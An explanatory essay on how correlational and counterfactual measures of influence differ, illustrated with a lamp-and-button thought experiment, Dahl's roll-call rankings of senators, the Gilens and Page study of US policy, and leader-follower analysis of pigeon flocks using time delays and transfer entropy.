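# Counterfactual and correlational measures of an agent's influence and power

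## Two ways to measure influence, and how a common cause separates them

An agent's influence on an outcome is how much its behaviour affects that outcome. The agent may be a voter, a bird in a flock or a running computer program, and the outcome may be a public event, such as the passing of a bill, or what other agents go on to do. Researchers measure influence in two ways. Correlational measures use only how often the agent's acts and the outcome occur together, while counterfactual measures use how the outcome would differ if the agent had acted otherwise. An agent's power is the influence it could have by choosing among the acts open to it, whether or not it ever exerts that influence.

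The two kinds of measure often agree, but they differ when agents behave alike for a shared reason, such as having read the same report, wanting the same thing, or following the same leader. An agent can then score highly on a correlational measure merely by doing what the influential agents do, so the measure can rank an agent with no effect on the result above one who affects it.

### The two measures

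Take an act that an agent either performs or does not, and an outcome that either occurs or does not. The simplest correlational measure is a difference between two conditional probabilities, a form that the political scientist Robert Dahl used in defining power:

P(outcome | agent acts) − P(outcome | agent does not act)

The bar means "given that", so the first term is the proportion of times the outcome occurred when the agent acted. A score of 1 means the outcome always occurs with the act and never without it. A score of 0 means the act does not help predict the outcome. Anyone with a record of acts and outcomes can compute the score.

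The counterfactual counterpart has the same shape, but the acts come about differently. Someone sets the act from outside, so that its usual causes no longer decide it. This is an intervention, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl marks it with the word "do":

P(outcome | do(agent acts)) − P(outcome | do(agent does not act))

This quantity is usually called the average causal effect. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) state in *Quantifying causal influences* that the probability of the outcome given the act is the same with or without the "do" only if the two are associated because the act influences the outcome, with no common cause of both.

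### A lamp with two buttons

Suppose a signal is on half the time, at random. Agents A and B each have a button. Each presses with probability 0.9 when the signal is on and 0.1 when it is off, and neither responds to the other. A lamp lights if and only if A presses. B's button is not connected to anything.

In 1,000 occasions, B presses on about 500. A also presses on 410 of those, 405 with the signal on and 5 with it off, so the lamp lights on 410 of the 500. When B does not press, the lamp lights on 90 of 500. B's correlational score is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, while A's is 1 − 0 = 1.

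If an experimenter holds B's button down on every occasion, the lamp lights half the time, because A presses half the time. It still lights half the time if the experimenter keeps B away from the button. B's counterfactual score is therefore 0, while A's is 1, as before.

A causal graph shows where the 0.64 comes from. Such a graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here one arrow runs from the signal to A's press, a second from the signal to B's press, and a third from A's press to the lamp. No arrow leaves B's press. The only route from B's press to the lamp goes backwards to the signal and then forwards through A. An observer who sees B press learns something about the signal, hence about A, hence about the lamp. An intervention on B erases the arrow from the signal to B's press, and the route is gone. (B's pressing is still good news for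 anyone who wants light and cannot see the signal, and decision theories differ on whether such news is a reason to press.)

The signal is a common cause of both agents' behaviour, so it makes them agree without either affecting the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this idea its standard probabilistic form in a book published in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), a common cause makes each of two events more probable, and the two events are independent once the state of the cause is known. Reichenbach called this "screening off". The signal screens off B from the lamp because, whether or not B presses, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 when the signal is on and 0.1 when it is off.

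### What more observations cannot settle

A longer record tends to bring B's score closer to 0.64. After a hundred occasions the score will usually be within about 0.15 of that value, and after ten thousand it will usually be within about 0.015. The score measures how much B's press helps to predict the lamp, and 0.64 is the correct value for that, not an error that more data would remove.

Different mechanisms can produce the same data. Suppose there is no signal. B tosses a coin to decide whether to press, A watches B and does the same with probability 0.82, and the lamp follows A. Every combination of presses and lamp states occurs as often as before, but B's influence is now 0.64 because A copies B. If A tosses the coin and B does the copying instead, the frequencies are again the same, but B's influence is 0. No amount of data about the buttons and lamp can distinguish the three mechanisms,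 since they all predict the same frequencies. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model that generates a probability distribution, and cannot be determined from the distribution alone.

Data on when A and B pressed could help. If B always pressed first, we could rule out that B copies A, but not that there is a hidden signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) reports a theorem of Pearl's that the order of events in time, with some further conditions, is enough to recover the causal graph from the probabilities. One of those conditions is that there are no unrecorded common causes, and in the lamp case we don't know whether that is true.

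### When the two measures agree

Randomising the act is the surest way to make the two measures agree. If a coin flip decides whether B presses, the signal no longer does, so the ordinary conditional probabilities equal the interventional ones. The observer can again calculate B's score from observed frequencies, and it is 0.

Where nobody can randomise, an observer can adjust for the common cause, provided the record includes it. The procedure is to compute the probability of the outcome separately for each state of the common cause, and then to average those figures by how often each state occurs. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives the general formula for the case in which the record covers all the direct causes of the act. For B it runs:

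P(lamp | do(B presses)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The sum for B not pressing is the same, so the difference is 0. The method depends on B sometimes going against the signal, as it does here one time in ten. The more closely an agent follows a common cause, the fewer such cases an observer has to compare. If B had pressed exactly when the signal was on, there would be no cases with the signal on and B idle, so the comparison would be impossible.

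Adjusting for everything on record is not safe either. In the story where B leads A, B influences the lamp through A's press, so an observer who adjusted for that press would hide B's real influence. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* explains that adjusting for a common effect of the act and the outcome is also a mistake, because it creates a misleading connection between them. The observer therefore needs to know something about the graph already to choose what to adjust for.

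Researchers have studied these difficulties most in social networks. Friends resemble one another partly because similar people become friends, a tendency known as homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose injuries also change their weight. An observer could easily mistake the weight changes for one student's influence on the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that this problem is normal in observational network data, because separating influence from shared traits requires strong assumptions about the social process or about how well the recorded traits cover the real ones.

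Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used an experiment to check how large the error can be and how much of it adjustment can remove. Facebook had randomly withheld from some users the news-feed stories showing that a friend had shared a particular link. Users who saw such a story were 6.8 times as likely to share the link as users from whom Facebook withheld the story. Comparing them instead with users who had simply not come across such a story gave a figure of 28.5, an overestimate of 320%. Adjusting for age and gender barely helped. Adjusting for how often the user had previously shared links from the same website lowered the figure to about 8.9, and adjusting for 3,719 variables, nearly all of them counts of past sharing, lowered it to 7.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

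This is encouraging, but it rests on unusually rich records of a habitual behaviour, and Eckles and Bakshy warn against applying the result to rare or new behaviours. The size of the error also depends on the formula. Measured as a difference of probabilities, the unadjusted effect was 0.126 percentage points against a true 0.111, only about 13% too high. Few people share any given link without prompting, so a small absolute error in that low probability produces a very large error in the ratio.

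### One occasion and many

An average causal effect describes many occasions, but people who ask about influence often mean a single one, such as whether a particular vote would have gone the other way. Pearl treats these as different levels of question. He reserves the word "counterfactual" for the question about a single case, which asks what would have happened when we already know what did.

Even a perfect experiment that measures an agent's average effect may not show whether the agent made a difference in a particular case. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation Through the Causal Marginal Problem* (Sani, Mastakouri and Janzing, 2023) gives an example that can be adapted to lamps. Agent D presses a button at random, and the lamp lights half the time whether or not D presses, so D's average effect is 0. One mechanism that would produce this is a hidden coin that decides the lamp's state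 by itself, so D never makes a difference. Another is a hidden coin that decides whether the lamp copies D's button or does the reverse. D then makes a difference every time, but the average effect is still 0 because pressing the button turns the lamp on in half the cases and off in the other half.

The experiment on D cannot tell these apart, but it can set limits on the probability that an occasion is of the kind where pressing would light the lamp and not pressing would leave it dark. This probability is at least P(lamp | press) − P(lamp | no press), or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smaller of P(lamp | press) and P(no lamp | no press). For D the limits are 0 and 0.5, and one mechanism lies at each limit. For A, both limits are 1. An experiment on B's button would give the same limits as for D, so we have to look at the wiring, rather than at averages from an experiment, to see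 that B's press never affects the lamp.

Knowing that two agents share a common cause leaves a similar gap. Reichenbach imagined a theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill together because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted on 10% of occasions and makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, against 0.1 otherwise. On a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88. The shared restaurant explains why the illnesses go together over a season, but it may not have caused them on this particular night.

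### Acts with more than two values

A pigeon can turn through any angle and a program can produce any of a vast number of texts, so a difference between acting and not acting will not always do. The usual correlational measure for such cases is mutual information, which comes from the theory of communication. For an act X and an outcome Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Each term compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if act and outcome were unrelated. With logarithms to base 2, the total is the average number of bits that the act reveals about the outcome, and it is 0 exactly when the two are independent. A's press carries 1 bit about the lamp and B's about 0.32. The formula is symmetrical in X and Y, so it gives no direction of influence, and, as Janzing and colleagues point out, a common cause can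 make it positive where no arrow joins the two at all. The remedy is the one already described, which is to compute it from acts that someone has set by intervention.

Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If A pressed only once in a thousand occasions, the lamp would respond just as reliably, but the mutual information would fall from 1 bit to about 0.01. Janzing and colleagues call this factual influence. They contrast it with potential influence, the mutual information there would be if the agent took its actions with the frequencies that maximize it. For A that is still 1 bit. Potential influence is close to what power means for an agent that seldom uses it.

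### When an error changes the order

To find out which agents matter most, a correct ranking is enough. The correlational measure gives B a badly wrong score, but it still ranks A first and B second, as the counterfactual measure does.

We can add a third agent, C, who tosses a coin and ignores the signal, and rewire the lamp so that each time it follows A's button with probability 0.8 and C's with probability 0.2.

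| Agent | Correlational measure | Counterfactual measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B now ranks above C on the correlational measure, even though C has some influence over the lamp and B has none. The counterfactual measure ranks C above B.

The choice of formula can also change how agents rank, even without a common cause. An agent that raises an outcome's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 ranks above one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 if the measure is a ratio, but below it if the measure is a difference. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues for the difference, taken after an intervention. One of his arguments concerns combined effects. A heavier load of assignments should count as a stronger cause of passing an exam at all than of passing without honours only if it also makes honours more likely.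 He proves that, among measures that compare the outcome's probability under two settings of the cause, only differences, or measures that always give the same ranking as a difference, meet this condition in general.

Biased scores can still be useful. In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) consider advertisers who want to know how much an advertisement would change each customer's mind, but who choose whom to target by how likely each customer is to buy. This ranks customers correctly if both quantities rise with a single underlying trait, such as interest in the product. A biased score can even outperform an unbiased estimate of the effect, because the effects of advertising are small and the estimates are noisy. The argument is good where such a trait exists, but the lamp example has none, because B's score depends on how closely B follows the signal, while B's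 effect depends on whether a wire runs from the button.

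## Ranking United States senators from their recorded votes

A legislature seems a good place to measure influence because it records how each member voted and which bills passed. In the 1950s Robert Dahl and two colleagues used such records to rank United States senators by influence, and Dahl then explained how a senator with no influence could rank first.

### Power as a difference of probabilities

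Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl gives the example of a man who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman at a junction where most cars go straight ahead does have power over the drivers if they turn when he orders them to.

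The word "otherwise" makes this a counterfactual definition. Dahl saw that it raised the problem of how causing something differs from merely being associated with it. He thought that problem had no generally accepted solution, so he deliberately left it alone and used the difference of conditional probabilities introduced above, which he wrote as:

M = p1 − p2

The outcome is B's response, which has probability p1 when A acts and p2 when A does not. M, the difference p1 − p2, stands for *Macht*, the German for power. In Dahl's example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor does not change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead.

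In this example, Dahl stipulates that nothing else relevant in the student's environment has changed. M then equals the average causal effect of the threat, but the formula does not include this assumption, so on its own it is a correlational measure.

Dahl sets two further conditions. The first is a time lag, meaning that A's act must come before B's response. He imagines a company whose president announces policies that the top officials immediately obey, although the head of the sales department suggested every policy to him first. A record of who spoke first would correct the impression that the president is in charge. The second condition is a connection between A and B, or at least an opportunity for one. Dahl leaves "connection" undefined and uses it mainly to discard hopeless cases early. Neither condition rules out a common cause behind A's act and B's response.

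### Thirty-four senators

Before a vote, a senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Call the probabilities that the Senate then passes the bill p1, p2 and p3. The senator's power when supporting bills is p1 − p3, and when opposing them it is p3 − p2. Dahl adds the two:

M* = (p1 − p3) + (p3 − p2) = p1 − p2

Nobody had kept a systematic record of what senators did before votes, and reconstructing one for eight years was not feasible. Dahl and his colleagues, James March and David Nasatir, therefore took each senator's recorded vote as a sign of what he had done earlier. Roll calls show only votes for and against, so they can't be used to estimate p3, the probability for doing nothing, but M* does not need p3 because it cancels out.

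They studied the 34 senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, and ranked them once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Instead of computing M* for each senator, they compared senators two at a time. For senators S1 and S2 they worked out the proportion of bills that passed under each combination of votes:

| | S1 votes for | S1 votes against |
|---|---|---|
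| **S2 votes for** | p11 | p12 |
| **S2 votes against** | p21 | p22 |

S1 ranked above S2 only if both of these held:

|p11 − p12| > |p11 − p21|

|p21 − p22| > |p12 − p22|

The left side of each line is how much the passage rate changes with S1's vote while S2's stays the same, and the right side is how much it changes with S2's vote while S1's stays the same. As long as bills pass more often with a senator's support than without it, both lines reduce to p21 > p12, so the bills on which the two senators agreed don't affect their ranking. For example, Senator George outranks Senator Knowland if the bills that George favoured and Knowland opposed passed more often than the bills that Knowland favoured and George opposed.

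Thirty-four senators form 561 pairs. The researchers tabulated 158 of them for foreign policy and 206 for tax, so each ranking rests on a minority of the possible comparisons. Hayden and Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy, but Magnuson tied for 27th on tax. McCarran came last on foreign policy but seventh on tax. George came first on tax, and Morse and Kilgore tied for last. Dahl found that the results roughly matched what general knowledge of the Senate would lead one to expect. This match supports the rankings only mildly, because people may judge who is powerful by noticing who tends to win.

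### The chameleon and the satellite

Dahl recognized that a senator can get the maximum score without influencing any votes. Suppose a senator takes no position before the vote, guesses how the majority will go, and votes with it. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. His M* is then 1, and he wins every paired comparison because p21 is 1 and p12 is 0. Dahl calls him a chameleon and remarks that in this case the Senate has power over the senator. In a Senate that passes half its bills, a chameleon who guesses correctly on nine in ten of the bills that pass and nine in ten of those that fail still scores 0.8.

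A special case is the satellite, a senator who copies one powerful colleague. Dahl uses Senator Hoey as an example, though he stresses that he has no evidence that Hoey behaved this way. Nearly every seasoned observer considered Senator George the most powerful man in the Senate. If Hoey always followed George, the two would have identical voting records and so identical ranks, even if Hoey influenced nobody. George's decision would cause both Hoey's vote and any other votes George brought with him. Comparing Hoey with George directly would not reveal this, because the comparison uses only cases where the two disagree, and there would be none.

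A chameleon or a satellite still casts one vote, and in a very close division that vote could be decisive, meaning that it would determine the result if all the other votes stayed the same. But the roll-call scores mostly measure success, which is getting the outcome one voted for.

Dahl replies that the problem lies in the data and not in the concept of power. In principle, he says, the repair is easy. An observer who knew which votes were mere guesses or copies could count them as "doing nothing", so that M* would cover only the bills that the senator had really worked for or against. But observations of senators before roll calls are hard to obtain, and rare for past sessions. The paper ends with an imaginary dialogue in which a strict "operationalist", who accepts only concepts tied to a procedure of measurement, proposes replacing the word "power" with Power 1, Power 2 and so on. A theoretician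 answers that M should stay as the standard for judging what is wrong with the measures in use.

We can test this reply by supposing that the missing observations turn up. Imagine a complete record of one senator's activity on 300 bills:

| Bills | What the senator did beforehand | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the public strongly supports | worked for them | 90 |
| 100 on which the public is divided | nothing | 50 |
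| 100 that the public strongly opposes | worked against them | 10 |

Unlike the chameleon, this senator makes speeches and lobbies colleagues weeks before each vote, so both the time lag and the connection are present. His M* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose his colleagues listen only to the public, so every bill would have fared the same if he had stayed at home. He then has no influence, but his score is still 0.8, even though no observations are missing.

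Dahl's reply is therefore half right. His verbal definition gives the correct answer here, because the Senate did only what it would have done anyway. His formula gives the wrong answer, and better records of the senator's activity would not correct it. The formula works only if nothing else relevant differs between the occasions when the senator acts and those when he does not, as was stipulated in the story of the student. Adjusting for public support is impossible here, because this senator always does the same thing on bills of the same kind.

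### How a moderate can look powerful

Macrae and Price (1959), in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, reviewed Dahl's concept and emphasised how hard it is to define power operationally. A scale position is a legislator's place in an ordering, for example from most liberal to most conservative. A small calculation shows that this position alone can produce a high M*.

In a hypothetical example, five senators, numbered from left to right, vote purely on conviction and ignore each other. Every bill divides them at one of the four gaps between neighbours. Those on one side vote for it and those on the other vote against, and all the possible divisions are equally common. Senator 3, in the middle, is always in the majority and so has an M* of 1. Senators 2 and 4 are in the majority three-quarters of the time and score 0.5. Senators 1 and 5 are in the majority half the time and score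 0.

None of the five senators influences another, so the scores cannot reflect persuasion. They also do not match the effect of each senator's own vote. If Senator 3 switched sides while the others voted as before, the result would change on half the bills, and M* correctly ranks this senator first. The same switch by either Senator 1 or Senator 2 would change the result on one bill in four, yet M* is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other.

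The calculation also suggests why the same senators could rank so differently on foreign policy and on tax. A senator may be close to the middle of the Senate on one subject and far from it on the other. A difference in real influence would produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the rankings alone which explanation is correct.

### Two ideas of cause

Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared Dahl's definition with four others and concluded that they could not all measure the same thing. Three of the five, including Dahl's, concern power over other people. The social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright subtracts another person's force to resist from their force to comply. The sociologist Georg Karlsson defines my power over you as the gap between the best and the worst outcome I can give you. The other two definitions concern power over results. Lloyd Shapley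 and Martin Shubik measure a voter's chance of being the last member that a winning coalition needs. March, Dahl's colleague in the Senate study, measures how far a person's choice narrows the range of possible outcomes.

Riker shows that the difference matters by imagining three people who have equal chances of affecting an outcome and cannot affect each other. Each has one third of the power by Shapley and Shubik's measure, but no power over either of the others by Dahl's. The Senate study falls between these two kinds of measure because it takes a formula designed for one person's power over another and applies it to a senator's power over the whole Senate, whose decision includes that senator's own vote.

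Riker traces the disagreement to two ideas of cause. He takes the first from the philosopher Douglas Gasking, who compared causes to recipes. On this view, A causes B if people can make B happen by making A happen, as they can make iron glow by heating it. Riker places Dahl's definition here. He objects that recipes treat everything except the manipulated ingredient as fixed. A monopolist who restricts supply, for instance, will raise the price only if demand does not fall in the meantime. Riker prefers the second idea, that a cause is a necessary and sufficient condition, so B occurs if and only if A has occurred. He recommends that definitions of power move toward this second idea, because he thinks only a full account of the outcome will explain it.

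The chameleon, a senator who votes for whichever side he expects to win, is a good test of this advice. The recipe idea correctly denies him influence, because making him vote for a bill that would otherwise fail would only put him on the losing side. "If and only if" is less reliable, because bills pass if and only if a perfect chameleon votes for them, and the roll-call measure gave the wrong result because of that same pattern. Riker does say that proving necessity means proving that B would not have occurred unless A had, and the chameleon fails that requirement. But the counterfactual in the requirement excludes him, not the completeness of the explanation.

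### From acts to preferences

M can also miss influence. Suppose Congress drops a bill because everyone expects the president to veto it. The president has done nothing, so there is no act whose effect M could measure. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, after a 1937 discussion by Carl Friedrich. Baldwin writes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl changed his definition in 1976 to cover such cases, following a book by his student Jack Nagel. In the new version, A has influence when A's preferences, rather than A's acts, change what B does. Baldwin regards this as the only fundamental revision Dahl made to the concept.

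Preferences, like acts, can have common causes, so when a government adopts a policy that several groups want, we cannot tell from the record whose preferences influenced the decision.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to solve this problem for the United States as a whole. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured particular changes in federal policy. Gilens used the answers at different incomes to estimate support at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, which represented average citizens and economic elites respectively. People at the 90th percentile were comfortable but not rich, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. A third variable counted powerful interest groups for and against each change, giving strong positions twice the weight of mild ones and each additional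 group less weight than the one before. The outcome was whether the change took place within four years.

Gilens and Page discuss an earlier study of how often the US Chamber of Commerce got its way in Congress. They point out that this "batting average" measures influence only if the Chamber is not a chameleon, meaning an organisation that considers what is likely to succeed when it chooses its positions.

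They therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates how the outcome varies with one predictor while the others stay the same. They ran it with each set of preferences alone and then with all three together:

| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

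Each coefficient is roughly the change in the probability of adoption when the predictor goes from its lowest value to its highest. All three predictors seem to matter when tested separately, but the coefficient for average citizens drops almost to zero when they are tested together. With the other predictors at neutral values, raising support among the affluent from 20% to 80% raises the probability of adoption from about 18% to about 45%. When support among average citizens varies instead, the probability stays near 30%. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they often get what they want because affluent people want it too, which would put them in the position of Dahl's imaginary Hoey.

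### How much the preference data can show

Like the adjustment in the lamp example, regression relies on cases where the two groups' preferences differ, and such cases were scarce. The measured correlation between the preferences of average and affluent citizens was 0.94, where 1 would mean that either could be predicted perfectly from the other. Some of this agreement came from survey quirks that shifted all respondents' answers together. Gilens and Page estimated this effect from groups of similar questions asked in the same year, and after correcting for it they put the correlation at 0.78. The correction raises the share of variation in average citizens' preferences that is independent of affluent preferences from about 12% to about 39%.

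Bashir (2015) questioned whether the method is reliable even at a correlation of 0.78. He generated artificial data with the same correlations as the real data, chose the true coefficients himself, and counted how often regression recovered them. When the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, the estimate was 0.05 or less in more than 20% of trials. Even when it was 0.56, as high as the published figure for interest groups, this happened in more than 10%. The problem disappeared when the correlation between the two groups was weaker. He also reports that a true value of 0.41 would produce a gap as wide as the published one about 40% as often as a true value of 0.03 would. On those figures, the result favours 0.03 over 0.41 by only about two and a half to one.

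This conflicts with the precision that Gilens and Page claim. Their standard error for average citizens is 0.08, so a true value of 0.4 would be more than four standard errors above their estimate and should almost never produce a result like theirs. Bashir argues that the standard errors are misleading, because the intervals built from them often missed the true value in his simulations. But a high correlation between predictors does not normally cause that, since the standard errors grow as the estimates become less precise. Something else in the simulation is probably contributing, perhaps the step in which Bashir converts a continuous score into a yes-or-no outcome. His simulation gives a reason to doubt the published precision, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how large the error is.

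In another check, which does not depend on the simulation, Bashir swapped the two coefficients, giving 0.76 to average citizens and 0.03 to the affluent. The model correctly predicted almost as many policy changes as before. Its three predictors together account for only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. Peter Enns made a related argument in 2015. He found that even where middle-income and affluent people support policies to different degrees, they tend to rank them in much the same order, so policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent.

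Other critics looked only at questions on which the two groups disagreed. Bashir found 185 of these, and average citizens got the outcome they preferred on 47%. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien similarly concluded in 2017 that the rich and the middle class usually agree, and that when they disagree, the rich win only slightly more often.

This is good evidence against the popular summary that the rich almost always win, but weaker evidence about influence. About a third of the proposed changes (588 of 1,779) took place. If neither group had any influence and a third of proposals passed regardless, each group would win two-thirds of the disagreements in which it opposed the change and one-third of those in which it favoured it. A group could then do well just by preferring the status quo. Bashir notes that average citizens prefer the status quo more often than the affluent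 when the two disagree, so on these assumptions they should win more than half of the disagreements. They won 47%, which is only slight evidence of an advantage for the affluent, because with 185 cases chance alone can easily move the figure by four points, and changes that divide the two groups may not pass at the usual rate.

In a reply to their critics on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page called some of the critiques sensible and restated their finding that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence on policy. They had already answered the argument from win rates in their original paper, where they wrote that a group without independent influence need not lose, because others who do have influence may want the same things. They are right, so a win rate near one half can neither refute nor support their finding.

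Bashir adds that their causal claim rests only on putting several predictors into one regression, which may not be enough. If average citizens' opinions help shape those of the affluent, holding affluent opinion fixed hides part of average citizens' influence. And if a popular president campaigns for a policy, the campaign may both win over affluent voters and get the policy through Congress. The coefficient of 0.76 would then include the president's influence as well as that of affluent voters.

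## Ranking leaders in pigeon flocks by which bird turns first

Dahl required an act to come before the response it causes, but the Senate's roll calls show only how senators voted, not who decided first. The order of events is easier to observe in pigeon flocks, where GPS loggers can record each bird's position several times a second, so researchers can see which bird turned first. A measure that uses this order is still correlational, because researchers don't control what any bird does. If it could distinguish leaders from followers, observers could rank the members of a group without running an experiment.

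### Finding the delay between two birds

Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted loggers to 13 homing pigeons, birds that people breed to fly back to their loft from far away. They tracked flocks on 11 free flights around the loft and on four flights home from about 14 kilometres away. Most flocks had nine or ten birds, and none had fewer than seven. For each pair of birds i and j, the researchers computed:

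C_ij(τ) = ⟨ v_i(t) · v_j(t + τ) ⟩

Here v_i(t) is an arrow of length 1 pointing the way bird i is flying at time t. The dot product of two such arrows is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and the angle brackets mean an average over the flight. C_ij(τ) measures how closely j's heading matches the heading i had τ seconds before. The researchers computed C_ij(τ) for many delays τ and kept the delay that gave the highest value. If that delay is positive, j tends to turn after i, and they counted i as the leader of the pair.

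About 63% of pairs had a clear leader, and the average delay was 0.37 seconds. Twelve of the 15 flights had no loops, in which A led B, B led C and C led A. Each bird's score was its average delay relative to the rest of the flock, and these scores ranked nine birds. Scores from free and homing flights had a correlation of 0.80 across eight birds, so the order was fairly stable. Higher-ranked birds also tended to fly near the front.

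Nagy and colleagues concluded that some birds have more influence than others on the flock's decisions. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) questioned whether a strict hierarchy fully describes the flock, because the most common delay between two birds was zero. It interprets such pairs as responding to each other, although two birds that react to the same thing at the same moment would also have a delay of zero. *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) still uses the method, ranking birds by their delays in flocks of two, four and eight.

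### A gust that reaches one bird first

One bird can regularly turn before another without influencing it. Suppose A flies ahead of B, and at each step a gust pushes left or right at random. The gust reaches A immediately and B one step later. Each bird turns the way the gust pushes it with probability 0.9, and neither responds to the other. B's turn matches A's previous turn 82% of the time, while at any other delay the two match half the time. The delay method therefore ranks A as the leader, even though B would fly the same path if A were absent.

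The gust is a common cause, like the signal in the lamp example, except that it reaches the birds at different times. The delays in real flocks are short enough for this difference to matter. At 15 metres a second, a bird flying 5.5 metres ahead of another meets a patch of rough air about 0.37 seconds sooner. The high-ranked birds tended to fly in front.

The lack of loops doesn't rule out a gust either. If a gust passes through a flock of ten birds that ignore each other, and each bird turns when the gust arrives, each will seem to lead those the gust reaches later, so the flock will seem to form a perfect hierarchy. Nagy and colleagues compared their results with networks whose arrows pointed at random, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the hierarchy, but a hierarchy produced by a gust would also differ from those random networks. Consistency across flights is not decisive,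 because if the same birds usually fly in front, gusts will usually reach them first.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

The economist Clive Granger developed a stricter test of time order. *A Local Approach for Information Transfer* (2018) describes it as using a linear model to measure how well past values of one series help to predict future values of another. In the standard version, X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves a prediction that already uses Y's own past. If Y repeats a regular pattern, its own past may predict it perfectly, in which case X does not Granger-cause Y even if the two move in step.

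In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a version that does not assume a linear relationship. He called it transfer entropy. With one step of history, the transfer entropy from X to Y is:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here x and y are the present states of X and Y, y′ is Y's next state, and the sum runs over all combinations of the three. The fraction compares a prediction of y′ that uses both present states with a prediction that uses only Y's. If X adds nothing, the two predictions are equal and the logarithm is 0. The total is the mutual information between X's present state and Y's next state, given Y's present state. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can be different from X to Y than from Y to X. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a nonlinear form of Granger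 causality.

Schreiber demonstrated the advantage with a simulated row of units, each affecting only the next. At one connection strength, the units settled into alternating regularly between two states. The mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit because either one's state revealed the other's, even though no new information was passing between them. Transfer entropy was correctly 0 because each unit's own past already predicted its next state.

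This test fails for the gust because A's latest turn contains information about the next gust to reach B that B's own past does not. The transfer entropy is about 0.32 bits from A to B and 0 from B to A, which clearly suggests that A influences B, even though neither bird influences the other.

Schreiber recognised the problem in one of his examples, a recording of a sleeping patient's heart and breathing rates. Transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath than from breath to heart, but he noted that both might instead be responding to a common external trigger.

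### A bit that belongs to neither source

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, found a different fault, which appears even when there is no hidden cause. In their example, X is 0 or 1 at random at each step. Y's next state is the exclusive-or of the two present states, which means that it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| X now | Y now | Y next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
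| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y's next state can be predicted with certainty from the present states of X and Y together, but only guessed from either one alone. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, because X's present state removes all the uncertainty that remains once Y's is known. Y's present state would remove just as much if X's were known first. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the two together, and that it is a mistake to describe it as information flowing from X to Y.

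This is a good objection to the word "transfer", but it does not show that X lacks influence. If someone changed X from 0 to 1, Y's next state would change every time. X's average causal effect is 0 only because these changes cancel out, as they did for agent D in the lamp example. Here transfer entropy is better than the average causal effect at showing whether X makes a difference.

A second example from James and colleagues is a bigger problem for ranking agents. X and Y are now both random, and a third series, Z, is the exclusive-or of their previous states. Changing either X or Y alone would always change Z, but the transfer entropy from each of them to Z is 0, so the measure misses both influences.

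### When it helps to condition on more variables

Defenders of transfer entropy reply that an observer should account for the other sources. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) distinguishes "apparent" transfer entropy, which considers one source at a time, from "complete" transfer entropy, which also conditions on the target's other sources by including their states in both of the predictions that the formula compares.

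This solves the problem with Z. X and Y each supply 1 bit about Z when the other is known, so the measure now detects both influences. But the two scores cannot be shares of a total, since they add up to 2 bits and Z has only 1.

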